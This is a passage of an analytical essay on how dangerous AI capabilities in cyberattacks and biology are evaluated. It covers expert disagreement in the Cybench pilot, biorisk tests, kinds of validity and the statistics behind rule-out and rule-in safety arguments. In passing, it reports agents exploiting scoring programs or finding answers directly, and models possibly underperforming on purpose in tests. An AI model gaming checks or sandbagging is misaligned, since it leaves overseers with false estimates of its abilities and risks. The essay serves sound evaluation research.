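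Finally, both engineers might say 10 percent, and one would approve the AI system while the other would not. No experiment can settle that. If safeguards cost C, would prevent the attack, and the attack would cost H, they are worth having when the probability p of an attack satisfies:

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Someone who expects an attack to cause losses 200 times the cost of the safeguards would want the safeguards whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.5 percent, but at a ratio of 5 the threshold rises to 20 percent. Specialists can help estimate the losses and the cost, but someone accountable has to decide how to weigh them.

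### The Cybench pilot

In a pilot published in March 2025, Murray and colleagues tested whether experts could turn a benchmark score into a probability of harm. The scenario was a criminal group's attack on a large company, and the experts judged one step of the attack, creating and deploying malware. They were to assume that the group had completed the earlier steps and could get past the model's refusals. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without a model at 25 percent.

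The experts then saw five puzzles from Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest one the model could solve. They worked in two discussion groups during a two-hour online workshop that followed the IDEA protocol. On each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read and give an estimate, five minutes for discussion, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimates.

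Murray and colleagues invited 20 people. Eleven accepted, nine attended and seven answered every question. The researchers later excluded two of the seven, who had misread the question. Murray and colleagues report that the group's chance of success rose from 25 percent to 30–35 percent with the models of that time, and to 40–65 percent with a model that solves nearly everything in Cybench.

The discussion groups disagreed with each other, which these ranges don't show. The table shows the average of each group's published final estimates. The first two rows are based on seven people and the last three on five, because two people gave no estimates for the later puzzles.

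| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. The group also thought that the longer puzzles came close to real malware development. Group B thought that solving one isolated puzzle is unlike real malware development, which involves many messy, connected problems, and added that few people know how to use a model well. The two groups differed mainly about what a solved puzzle shows, and their disagreement grew as the puzzles got harder. Murray and colleagues therefore conclude that building more puzzles of this kind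 won't help.

For the hardest puzzle, the five final estimates were 38, 38, 70, 70 and 75 percent. The reported range for a saturating model, 40 to 65 percent, is a compromise between the low and high estimates and contains none of them.

The discussions may have caused part of the split. On the first puzzle, before anyone had discussed it, all but one of the answers across both groups were between 25 and 35 percent. One member of Group B wrote 75 percent, probably because of a misunderstanding, and then revised it to 30. After that discussion, everyone in Group A gave a higher first answer on the second puzzle than anyone in Group B. One member of Group B later wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus more on whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less on whether it was hard. But the groups may also have differed from the start. If three people had always leaned high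 and two had always leaned low, a random division into groups of three and two would have separated them perfectly one time in ten.

The pilot is much better evidence that experts interpret the same benchmark in incompatible ways than it is for any of its percentages. Five people are too few to show what security experts in general believe. If one member of Group B had sided with Group A on the last puzzle, the overall average would have risen from 58 to about 65 percent. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty, and five minutes is very little time to discuss an unfamiliar technical problem.

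The models it describes, o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also out of date. They reliably solved puzzles that had taken human teams up to about half an hour. *CT0* (2026) reports that over two years of releases, the best systems went from solving under 20 percent of its 33 puzzles to solving above 80 percent, with three attempts allowed at each. The estimates for a saturating model are therefore now more relevant, although success in one of three attempts is not the reliable success the experts had to assume. This progress doesn't show which group was right, because both had already assumed that the model could solve the puzzles.

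### The dispute over biology tests

Specialists have a similar disagreement about tests of biological knowledge. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) side with the critics, arguing that getting information is usually only an early step toward biological harm and that the physical steps still have to follow. They found three studies that compared people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Two of them, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant difference in performance. The third, by Anthropic, reported a "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge it. An earlier and more alarming study of students had no internet-only group. Peppin and colleagues want researchers to analyse all the steps that lead to harm.

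The critics' case is strongest if information is already easy to get. If 80 percent of the attackers who could manage every other step can already find the information they need, even a perfect source would raise the number of successful attacks by at most a quarter (1/0.8 = 1.25). If only 20 percent can find it, a perfect source could multiply successful attacks by five. The comparisons with the internet suggest that information is already easy to get, but studies of this size can miss a moderate effect, all three involved the same specialist firm, and the models are now old. Peppin and colleagues wrote that dismissing the danger would be irresponsible, and did not claim that it would never arrive.

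For the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight AI developers' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They identified two objections that the tests did not fully answer. The first is that some laboratory skill comes only from practice, and written questions can't test it. The second is that attackers also need equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

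Ho and Berg think the objection about manual skill is at least somewhat overstated. Virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles. Some unwritten laboratory knowledge can also be put into words, so a model that has this knowledge should worry sceptics too. As for equipment, people who fear the risk can reply that many people already have access to a laboratory.

The test builders' strongest argument comes from SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. It ranks theoretical arguments as the weakest evidence, followed in ascending order by tests on a model alone, trials with people, and real incidents. SecureBio compares tests on a model alone to experiments on cells in drug development, which are less convincing than a clinical trial but far cheaper. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on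 each new model. A large enough trial with people costs millions, and the models it tested may be a generation behind two months later. In SecureBio's view, people who dismiss all tests on a model alone are demanding better evidence than researchers can produce at the pace of new releases.

SecureBio argues that cheap, imperfect evidence from tests is better than pure argument until more trial results are available. It concedes that the link between scores and potential harm is "poorly understood", that answers can leak into training data, and that a standard test may miss abilities that a determined user could bring out. SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in their reputation. Several of the critics worked for AI developers, which have an interest in low estimates of the risk.

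Both sides accept that trials are stronger evidence than written tests. Much of the remaining dispute is about who should bear the burden of proof. The clearest example is Ho and Berg, who agree with the critics that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still conclude that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule the danger out. SecureBio points out that wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly restricting a safe one, which is a reason to act even while the evidence remains weak.

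Developers cause some avoidable disagreement by keeping test details secret. Ho and Berg describe a threshold in Anthropic's documents set at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25 percent, which would put the threshold at 125 percent, and Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. Publishing that range would hardly help an attacker, and outsiders could then debate the result instead of guessing what the numbers mean.

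### Hard questions or a disputed answer key

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is an attempt to answer the critics. Its questions, often with images, are about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong, and they focus on practical knowledge that people can't find on the internet. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives the same expert average for a virology test with images, which is probably the VCT. On that test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 percent and Claude Mythos Preview 57.4 percent. Anthropic treats a score at or above the expert average as notable.

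An expert score of 22.1 percent could mean that the questions are very hard. It could also mean that the answer key is wrong, or that it contains one of several defensible answers, in which case a high score would only show that a model thinks like the people who wrote the test. Suppose a share k of the key is wrong and experts lose the point on each of those questions. If they really know the answer to a share t of the questions, their score s will be:

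$$s = t(1-k)$$

If experts knew 80 percent of the answers but scored only 22.1 percent, 72 percent of the answer key would have to be wrong. The models' results make that unlikely. If a model gives the key's answer only when the key is right, a model score of 57.4 percent means that at most 42.6 percent of the key is wrong, and that the experts know at most 39 percent of the answers. Mistakes in the key could therefore explain some of the experts' low score, but probably not most of it. This reasoning fails if the model saw the answers in training or learned the question writers' habits, since it could then match the key even where the key is wrong.

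Strict marking can also produce low scores. If each question on a test asks people to judge five statements and gives credit only when all five judgements are right, someone who judges each statement correctly 75 percent of the time will score about 24 percent. That person could still be very useful in a laboratory, so a model that outscores experts on such a test might be only a little more helpful than they are.

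Evaluators can find out which explanation is right without writing new questions. If experts who worked separately give many different wrong answers, the question is probably hard, but if most of them choose the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. The evaluator can then show the experts the official answer with its reasoning and record how many accept it. A laboratory can also check the answers to a sample of harmless questions by experiment. Removing the disputed questions would make the score more informative, even if the test became much shorter.

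### Agreement is not validity

In the Cybench pilot, Group A closely agreed on 70 to 75 percent for the hardest puzzle, while Group B unanimously gave 38 percent. Either group would have looked reliable to an evaluator who had convened only that one, even though at least one of them was badly wrong.

Adding more experts doesn't solve this problem if they share an error. If every expert is off by the same amount b in the same direction, and their individual errors also vary with a standard deviation of s, the expected squared error of the average of n experts is:

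$$E = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

With a shared error of 15 percentage points and a standard deviation of 15, the typical error (the square root of E) is about 17 points for a panel of 4 and 15 points for a panel of 100. The larger panel's average varies much less, but it is still centered 15 points away from the true value.

The best evidence that experts share errors comes from a forecasting exercise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

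| Share of novices who complete three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups overestimated how much the models would help, and the virologists overestimated the novices' success most. Perhaps people with years of laboratory experience forget how hard the work was to learn, though the survey didn't test that. The comparison between groups is uncertain because the groups were small and there was only one trial. Still, evaluators would most naturally ask virologists to choose the tasks, and the virologists' knowledge of the work did not make them good at predicting how novices would do.

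Specialists have also underestimated how soon models would pass a written test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of the 46 specialists in the earlier epidemic survey expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the VCT until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts in the later survey overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. An evaluator who trusted both sets of forecasts would have expected a pass on the VCT to come years later than it did, and to bring more practical help than it probably did.

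Experts may also not realise when their estimates are far from their colleagues'. In a study of ransomware, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they knew that well-informed colleagues disagreed. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because they had ignored that figure. Murray and colleagues add that distance from the group is not the same as error, because "all experts might be far from the true value".

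### Tasks that would move both camps

Since agreement can be wrong, an evaluator shouldn't choose tasks mainly because experts agree on them. A better criterion is whether the result would change the minds of people who currently disagree. How far a result should move someone depends on how much more likely it is from a dangerous model than from a harmless one:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

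Suppose, using invented numbers, that a critic and a test builder both start with a 10 percent probability that a model is dangerous. Both think a dangerous model would pass a knowledge test 95 percent of the time. The critic thinks a harmless model would pass 80 percent of the time, because passing takes only book learning, while the test builder says 30 percent. Both expect a trial with novices to show that 60 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones clearly help the novices.

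| Result | Critic's new probability | Test builder's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes the knowledge test | 12% | 26% |
| Model fails the knowledge test | 3% | 1% |
| Trial finds clear help | 57% | 57% |
| Trial finds no clear help | 4% | 4% |

Here a pass on the knowledge test changes the test builder's view but hardly affects the critic's, as the hardest puzzle did with Groups A and B. A failure reassures both, and SecureBio recommends its tests partly for ruling capabilities out. Knowledge tests can therefore settle arguments as long as models fail them. Leading models now score far above the expert average on the VCT, so it is probably much less useful for this now.

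For Group B, a useful task would have people of ordinary criminal skill work on the connected problems that a single puzzle leaves out. If they did much better with the model, Group B would have to raise its estimate. Otherwise, Group A would have to lower its own. Murray and colleagues recommend trials of this kind. They also suggest combining methods whose weaknesses are unrelated, so that an objection to one doesn't apply to the others.

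Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to suppose that a future laboratory trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without. The median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, and rose in every group of forecasters. A trial that measures uplift therefore seems to matter to people with quite different starting views.

The actual result changed their forecasts less. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The range of opinion narrowed noticeably, but the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not explain all of the narrowing.

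Before the result, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. The 15 people who predicted the trial best had the most accurate view of what novices can do in a laboratory, yet the middle half of their forecasts of the danger still ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, a factor of about 70. Most of their disagreement must be about other things, perhaps how many people would attempt an attack or what equipment they could get, so better laboratory tasks won't resolve it.

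People are also imperfect at predicting what will persuade them. In the earlier survey, matching the top virologists on the VCT was one of the abilities that raised the median expert's estimate from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. AI then matched them, yet the median forecast in the later survey, made before the trial result, was again 0.3 percent. The comparison is loose because the two surveys had different participants and somewhat different definitions of an outbreak, but it is still a reason to write down what each side expects to conclude and to ask the same people again afterwards.

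Both sides should also agree on the participants and the setting before a trial starts. SecureBio warns that evidence that models help novices may not persuade someone who worries about people with some training. Ho and Berg note that a trial much shorter than a real attempt can understate the danger, while one that supplies the laboratory can overstate it. Such objections are easy to address when designing the trial, but if they are raised after it ends, one side may dismiss the results.

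Few evaluators can afford such a trial for every new model. SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", cheap tests whose results track those of the trials. Researchers would study the records of a trial, find the points where a model failed to help participants, and write an automated task for each one. They could run these tasks on later models for a tenth of the trial's cost or less. The link to the trial would give critics a reason to take these tasks seriously that they don't have with an ordinary benchmark. But it's hard to know whether that link still holds when a new model fails in new ways.

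The infrastructure official can apply the same idea at almost no cost by asking each of her two engineers, before the next test, to write down which result would change his estimate and by how much. If one writes that no result on the practice network would, she should spend her money on a different test, perhaps one on a copy of a real plant's network with its usual security staff on duty. If the new result brings both engineers' estimates to 10 percent and they still disagree about whether to approve the system, she doesn't need another task, because they disagree about how much risk to accept, which is her decision.

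## When a test result supports a claim about risk

Someone has to write down which claim a test result is meant to support before anyone can judge whether the result is valid. In the infrastructure official's test, the model reached the protected machine on the practice network in 3 of 20 attempts. This is good evidence that the model can reach that machine, but poor evidence that it would help insiders disrupt real plants.

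### Kinds of validity

Psychologists developed the vocabulary for this problem while testing human abilities, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) applies it to AI.

Content validity is the extent to which the tasks cover everything the claim is about. If a cyber test has a model find flaws in software but never exploit them, it has poor content validity for a claim about cyberattacks, because an attacker has to do both.

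Criterion validity is the extent to which a score tracks an outcome or measure that people already trust. A written virology test would have criterion validity if models that scored higher on it also gave novices more help in a laboratory. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares this with medicine, where a substitute measure supports a claim about patients' health only if it predicts health in the group the claim covers. For most dangerous capabilities, evaluators lack ground truth for the outcome itself, so they have to compare scores with something they can measure, such as the results of a trial with volunteers.

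Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the abstract ability it is named after. A model may solve a hacking puzzle because it remembers a published solution, in which case the score measures memory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric for grading studies on construct validity. A study gets the top grade only if it separates the ability from similar ones, such as strategic deception from a habit of telling users what they want to hear. It must also address simpler explanations, such as memorization or plain obedience to instructions.

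External validity is the extent to which a result holds in other settings. The official's practice network has no security staff, so a method that works there may fail in a plant where someone reads the alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how similar tasks are to one another. Researchers would then extend a finding only to tasks similar enough for the proxy task to predict performance reasonably well, for example with an R² above 0.25 on new data. That threshold is modest, since a proxy that meets it may leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers can also check a proxy's predictions only on tasks they are allowed to run, so any prediction about the dangerous task itself is still an extrapolation.

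Salaudeen and colleagues add consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test. For example, if developers train models to score well on the test, the score can change without the ability changing.

None of these is a fixed property of a test. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the test measured. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

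The claim also determines which kind of validity matters most. If the official claims only that the model would succeed on similar practice networks, she needs content and external validity. If she claims it would do well in a trial with people, she mainly needs criterion validity, because she is predicting one measurable result from another. If she claims it has "dangerous hacking ability", she needs construct validity, which is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe such an ability directly.

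The same flaw in a test can cause different problems depending on the claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) discusses tests that limit how much text a model can process in one attempt. The limit invalidates the measurement if the claim is about what the model can do at all, because the model might have succeeded with a higher limit. The measurement is sound if the claim is only about what the model can do within that exact limit, but it remains uncertain whether real users will have the same limit.

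### The rule-out argument

A rule-out claim usually depends on an argument with five premises:

1. The harm requires a certain step, S.
2. Any model able to do S would pass task T.
3. The evaluators got the model's best performance.
4. The model failed T.
5. Nothing relevant will change after the test.

If all five hold, the model cannot do S, so the harm cannot result from the model doing S. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument. The paper adds that the people who look for dangerous uses must be about as good at finding them as the model and its users are.

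*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers cyberattacks in detail. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, long used in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In one of the template's threat models, which is close to the official's, a technical person with no security training uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer must show that the model doesn't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence.

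Writing the premises down makes it easier to see how much the conclusion depends on them. If each of the five premises independently has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 59 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require each premise to be about 99 percent likely. If a premise is false, the model may still be harmless, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think so. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false and suggest that later work attach probabilities. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a method for attaching them in safety cases generally.

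### Bottlenecks and ways around them

The bottleneck argument depends on the premise that the harm requires S. If every insider has to get from an ordinary machine to a restricted one, and the model can't help with that step, its help with the others seems not to matter. The argument is attractive because one well-chosen task can replace tests of all the other steps.

A model's failure on a test task doesn't show that risk is low if the attacker can find a substitute for the step being tested. An insider who can't break into a restricted machine might persuade a colleague to log in for him, which doesn't require the skill the task measured. He could also get help from a hired specialist or a second AI model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that one model may be good at ideas and another at implementation, so an attacker who uses both can get past a bottleneck that would stop either model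 alone. The insider might also damage the operator's business through systems that aren't connected to the restricted machine.

A model can also fail the bottleneck test and still provide a great deal of uplift if some people can get past the bottleneck without help. Suppose that 5 percent of insiders can reach the restricted machine by themselves, and that 10 percent of those could complete the rest of the attack. One insider in 200 would succeed. A model that is useless for reaching the machine but raises the chance of completing the rest to 80 percent would let one in 25 succeed, eight times as many.

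Bottlenecks also differ between actors. CSIS compares the path to harm to a ladder on which every actor has already built some of the rungs. A model that supplies one missing rung may not help a novice who lacks five others, but it may give a trained expert or a state programme the only rung they still need.

Goemans and colleagues reply that a developer doesn't have to list every path. They argue that it can test the easiest ones, which need the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that can't enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones. This is reasonable if the same tasks are easy for models and people. But Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that models learn from different data and in different ways, so their strengths may differ radically from those of humans. A model could therefore fail to enable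 the path that is easiest for people but still enable one that is hard for them.

For kinds of attack nobody has seen before, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for withdrawing the model quickly. They acknowledge that the harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product.

Developers can also choose a type of assessment that doesn't depend on a bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum describes three types in common use:

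| Type of assessment | Why a reassuring result should count | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | The model scores lower than one already judged safe | It has a new kind of ability that the old tests don't measure |
| Bottleneck | The model can't do a step that the harm requires | The step has a substitute, or the experts chose the wrong one |
| Threat simulation | People with the model do little better at a long stretch of the path | The trial was too small, or a slightly different scenario would have gone differently |

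A relative assessment takes days and is often enough for models well below the leading ones. It becomes less reliable as models approach a danger threshold, where a small gain on a general benchmark may correspond to a large gain in dangerous ability. A bottleneck assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results cause concern. A threat simulation is the most expensive test and tends to come last. In the Forum's outline, a developer moves on to a simulation when it can no longer identify a bottleneck that the model fails, which means the earlier arguments for safety have failed.

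### What a failed task shows

Even if the harm does require S, a model may fail the task for reasons unrelated to S. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives examples from tests of AI agents. An agent may run into a CAPTCHA, exceed a request limit, or get stuck on a badly built button. An attacker could get past these obstacles in seconds, so the failure reveals a fault in the test.

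The best reply is to try the task on someone who can certainly do S. If experienced engineers can't get through the practice network either, a model's failure on it is little evidence that the model can't do S. Goemans and colleagues recommend measuring how people at each skill level perform without the model, which also helps show what score should count as dangerous. They warn that evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly on, because developers want to release their products. Outside review of the tasks reduces this problem. It helps less with another problem they mention, that several abilities may be more useful together than one would expect from their separate scores.

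The assumption that evaluators got the model's best performance has often been wrong. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of one class of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better working method, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A developer who relied on the 5 percent figure would have badly underestimated the model's ability to exploit these flaws.

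Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until no accidental failures remain and further effort brings little gain. The effort should also match the threat, so a test about unskilled attackers needs less effort than a test about states. Even then, a state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software flaws. Setting the danger threshold low partly compensates for this disadvantage.

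Barnett and Thiergart aren't satisfied with that reply, arguing that there is no principled way to tell whether anyone has found a model's best performance, so tests can set a lower bound on its abilities but never an upper one. They accept that this matters less for misuse, where evaluators only have to find what attackers could find. Evaluators have an advantage over most attackers because they can use versions of the model that don't refuse and train them further for the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights. They may have no advantage when the model itself causes the harm, because it may be able to use abilities that testers never brought out, or may deliberately underperform in the test.

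Failing a task can be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, though it never proves it. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a capable model would fail, which evaluators can estimate by running the same test on a model known to have the ability. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, a capable model failed nearly all the time, so the low score was almost no evidence of inability. A failure is much stronger evidence if the test detects the known ability in 19 cases out of 20.

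"The model failed" is itself a statistical claim. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, ask when evaluators can conclude that a model's true success rate p is below a danger threshold p₀. If the model never succeeds in n independent attempts, they can conclude this with 95 percent confidence when:

$$(1-p_0)^n \leq 0.05$$

To conclude with 95 percent confidence that a model's success rate is below 1 percent, an evaluator needs 299 attempts without a success. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator needs 473 attempts in total. An evaluator who wants the same overall confidence about ten capabilities can divide the permitted error by ten, which raises the number to 528 failed attempts for each. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited findings of "no dangerous capability" involved too few attempts to support the policy claims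 that accompanied them. Their partial remedy is a procedure that checks results as they come in and needs up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

The official's model succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts on the practice network, so she can't use that network to rule anything out. If the attempts were independent, she can be 95 percent confident that the model's success rate there is at least about 4 percent.

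The remaining premise is that nothing relevant will change. The Frontier Model Forum notes that methods for getting more out of a model often improve quickly after its release, so a model that fails a task in the laboratory may be able to do it months later. Users may also train the model further, and *Safety Cases* requires that it stay incapable even as it learns or people modify it. Developers can leave a margin below the danger threshold and give each result an expiry date, then repeat the test when it expires. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but once a model's weights are public, the developer can't recall it when its result expires. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for such a model needs much more foresight.

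Some developers extend the argument to models that don't exist yet. They test for a weaker, earlier ability and assume that further development is safe until that ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous ability may follow the earlier one before the next test, or that both may appear together. In an earlier paper, they argued that developers should state and justify such assumptions openly as part of a safety case.

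### The rule-in argument

A claim that a model is dangerous needs premises of its own:

1. The model passed T by doing the task.
2. Any model that passes T could also do S in real conditions.
3. The actors in the threat model could get the same performance from it.
4. They can manage every other step.
5. They couldn't have got this help elsewhere.

Agents often break the first of these. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports cases in which agents found the answers directly, exploited the scoring program, or took a shortcut that happened to satisfy it. Evaluators can't see this from a final score, so they have to read the records of what the agent did. If the agent did the work, they can rerun the task to check that the success was not luck.

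A model that genuinely passes a test may still fail under real conditions. *Open-World Evaluations* argues that developers can optimize for any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark, so a model can master the test without gaining the wider ability. The paper recommends adding long, messy tasks in real settings, but concedes that people easily dismiss such tests as unscientific. Evaluators usually can't test dangerous abilities in real settings, so they have to make the artificial setting harder instead.

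A skilled tester's success may also overstate what the intended actor could do. A 2024 online essay, *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, considers a model that correctly diagnoses an expert's laboratory problem. A layperson might not know what to ask the model or be able to act on its answer. Only a test with laypeople can show whether they could do both.

Critics can accept all this and still argue that the actor would fail at some other step. A trial that measures uplift over most of the path is the best response to this objection. If most people succeed both with and without the model, the danger is real but the model isn't causing it, so safeguards on the model would do little to reduce it.

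### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The two arguments need tasks of different difficulty because they depend on opposite implications:

$$\text{rule-out: can do } S \Rightarrow \text{passes } T \qquad\qquad \text{rule-in: passes } T \Rightarrow \text{can do } S$$

A failed test can rule out a capability only if the test task T is no harder than the real step S. Otherwise a model could fail T and still be able to do S. For a pass to show that a model has the capability, T must be at least as hard as S, because a model could pass an easier test and still fail at the real step.

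| | Model fails | Model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Task easier than the real step | Good evidence that it can't do the step | Little evidence of danger |
| Task harder than the real step | Little evidence of safety | Good evidence that it can do the step |

For one task to show danger when a model passes and safety when it fails, the task must be exactly as hard as the real step, and nobody can confirm that without attempting the real step. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) gives the example of guessing someone's password by looking at them. A model that could do this would be alarming, but one that couldn't might still be dangerous. Duvenaud adds that the same task can be trivial or impossible depending on the set-up. For example, misleading a trusting novice is much easier than misleading an expert, and evaluators often don't know which a real attacker would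 face.

A test can also be easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others. The official's practice network is easier to attack than a real plant because no one is watching it, but harder if the model has to stop after an hour when a real insider could take weeks. A pass may then be due to the missing staff, and a failure may be due to the time limit. She can fix this by building two versions. One has no staff and no time limit, so a model that fails it would very probably fail in the plant. The other has unusually alert staff and a tight time limit, so a model that passes it would very probably succeed in the plant. If a model passes the easy version and fails the hard one, she at least knows that her tests haven't settled whether it would succeed in the plant.

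Most tests so far have been the easy kind. The 2024 essay criticizes developers for replacing each test that models pass with a slightly harder one, so that people always treat a failure as reassuring but never find a pass convincing. It predicted that models might match experts on all existing tests as soon as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. OpenAI and Anthropic did add safeguards in 2025 without definitive evidence of danger, but safeguards cost far less than halting development, which is the sort of measure the essay refers to.

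The essay proposes starting with the most convincing test imaginable. Non-experts would attempt a harmless version of the whole project, with a budget and a few months, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Evaluators would then look for cheaper versions that stay as convincing as possible. People would still have to agree on what success rate, such as 5 percent or 50 percent, would justify drastic action. Duvenaud's team at Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it tried to combine separate thresholds for hacking, planning and manipulating people. He says the combination became "a big mess" that the team felt it couldn't defend.

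### How far one result should move a belief

Most real tasks support a claim only partly, and a calculation with invented numbers shows what such a task is worth. Suppose that a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous before the test. A dangerous model passes the task 90 percent of the time and a safe one 30 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such models:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 200 dangerous models | 180 | 20 |
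| 800 safe models | 240 | 560 |

A fail lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to 3.4 percent, because 20 of the 580 models that fail are dangerous. A pass raises it to 43 percent (180 of 420), so a model that passes is still more likely to be safe than dangerous. This task is therefore better for ruling danger out than for ruling it in.

The calculation assumes that the task works. Suppose instead that the task has a 50 percent chance of being uninformative, for example because the result depends on a fault in the practice network, and that every model then passes half the time. In the 500 cases where the task works, 10 dangerous and 280 safe models fail. In the 500 where it doesn't, 50 dangerous and 200 safe models fail. In total, 60 of the 540 models that fail, or 11 percent, are dangerous. A pass now raises the chance that a model is dangerous to only 30 percent.

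Of those 60 dangerous models, 50 come from the cases in which the task shows nothing. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from doubt about the test. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes this point about scientific risk assessments in general, with particle physics experiments as its main case. A calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability of danger D has two parts:

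$$P(D) = P(D \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(D \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})$$

The possibility that an argument is unsound matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. Suppose a developer calculates a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw adds 10 in a million to the risk, ten times the calculated figure. More careful testing that relies on the same argument would hardly reduce the total.

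### Adding more tasks

When one task is in doubt, whether adding others helps depends on whether they could be wrong for the same reason. The next table continues the example for a model that fails every task. In the middle column, each task has an independent 50 percent chance of being uninformative. In the last column, there is a single 50 percent chance of a flaw that affects all the tasks. If the flaw is present, every task gives the same result, with pass and fail equally likely.

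| Tasks failed | Chance of danger if every task works | If each task may have its own flaw | If all may share one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3% | 13% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 0.02% | 19% |

Adding more tasks soon overcomes the doubt if their flaws are separate, because it is unlikely that all of them are broken, but if the tasks share a flaw, a second failure adds no evidence. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a work on how people should combine reports from imperfect sources, uses the term "randomizer" for a source whose reports don't depend on the truth. Such reports leave confidence unchanged. Ten tasks with the same flaw are equivalent to a single randomizer, so running all ten doesn't change confidence either.

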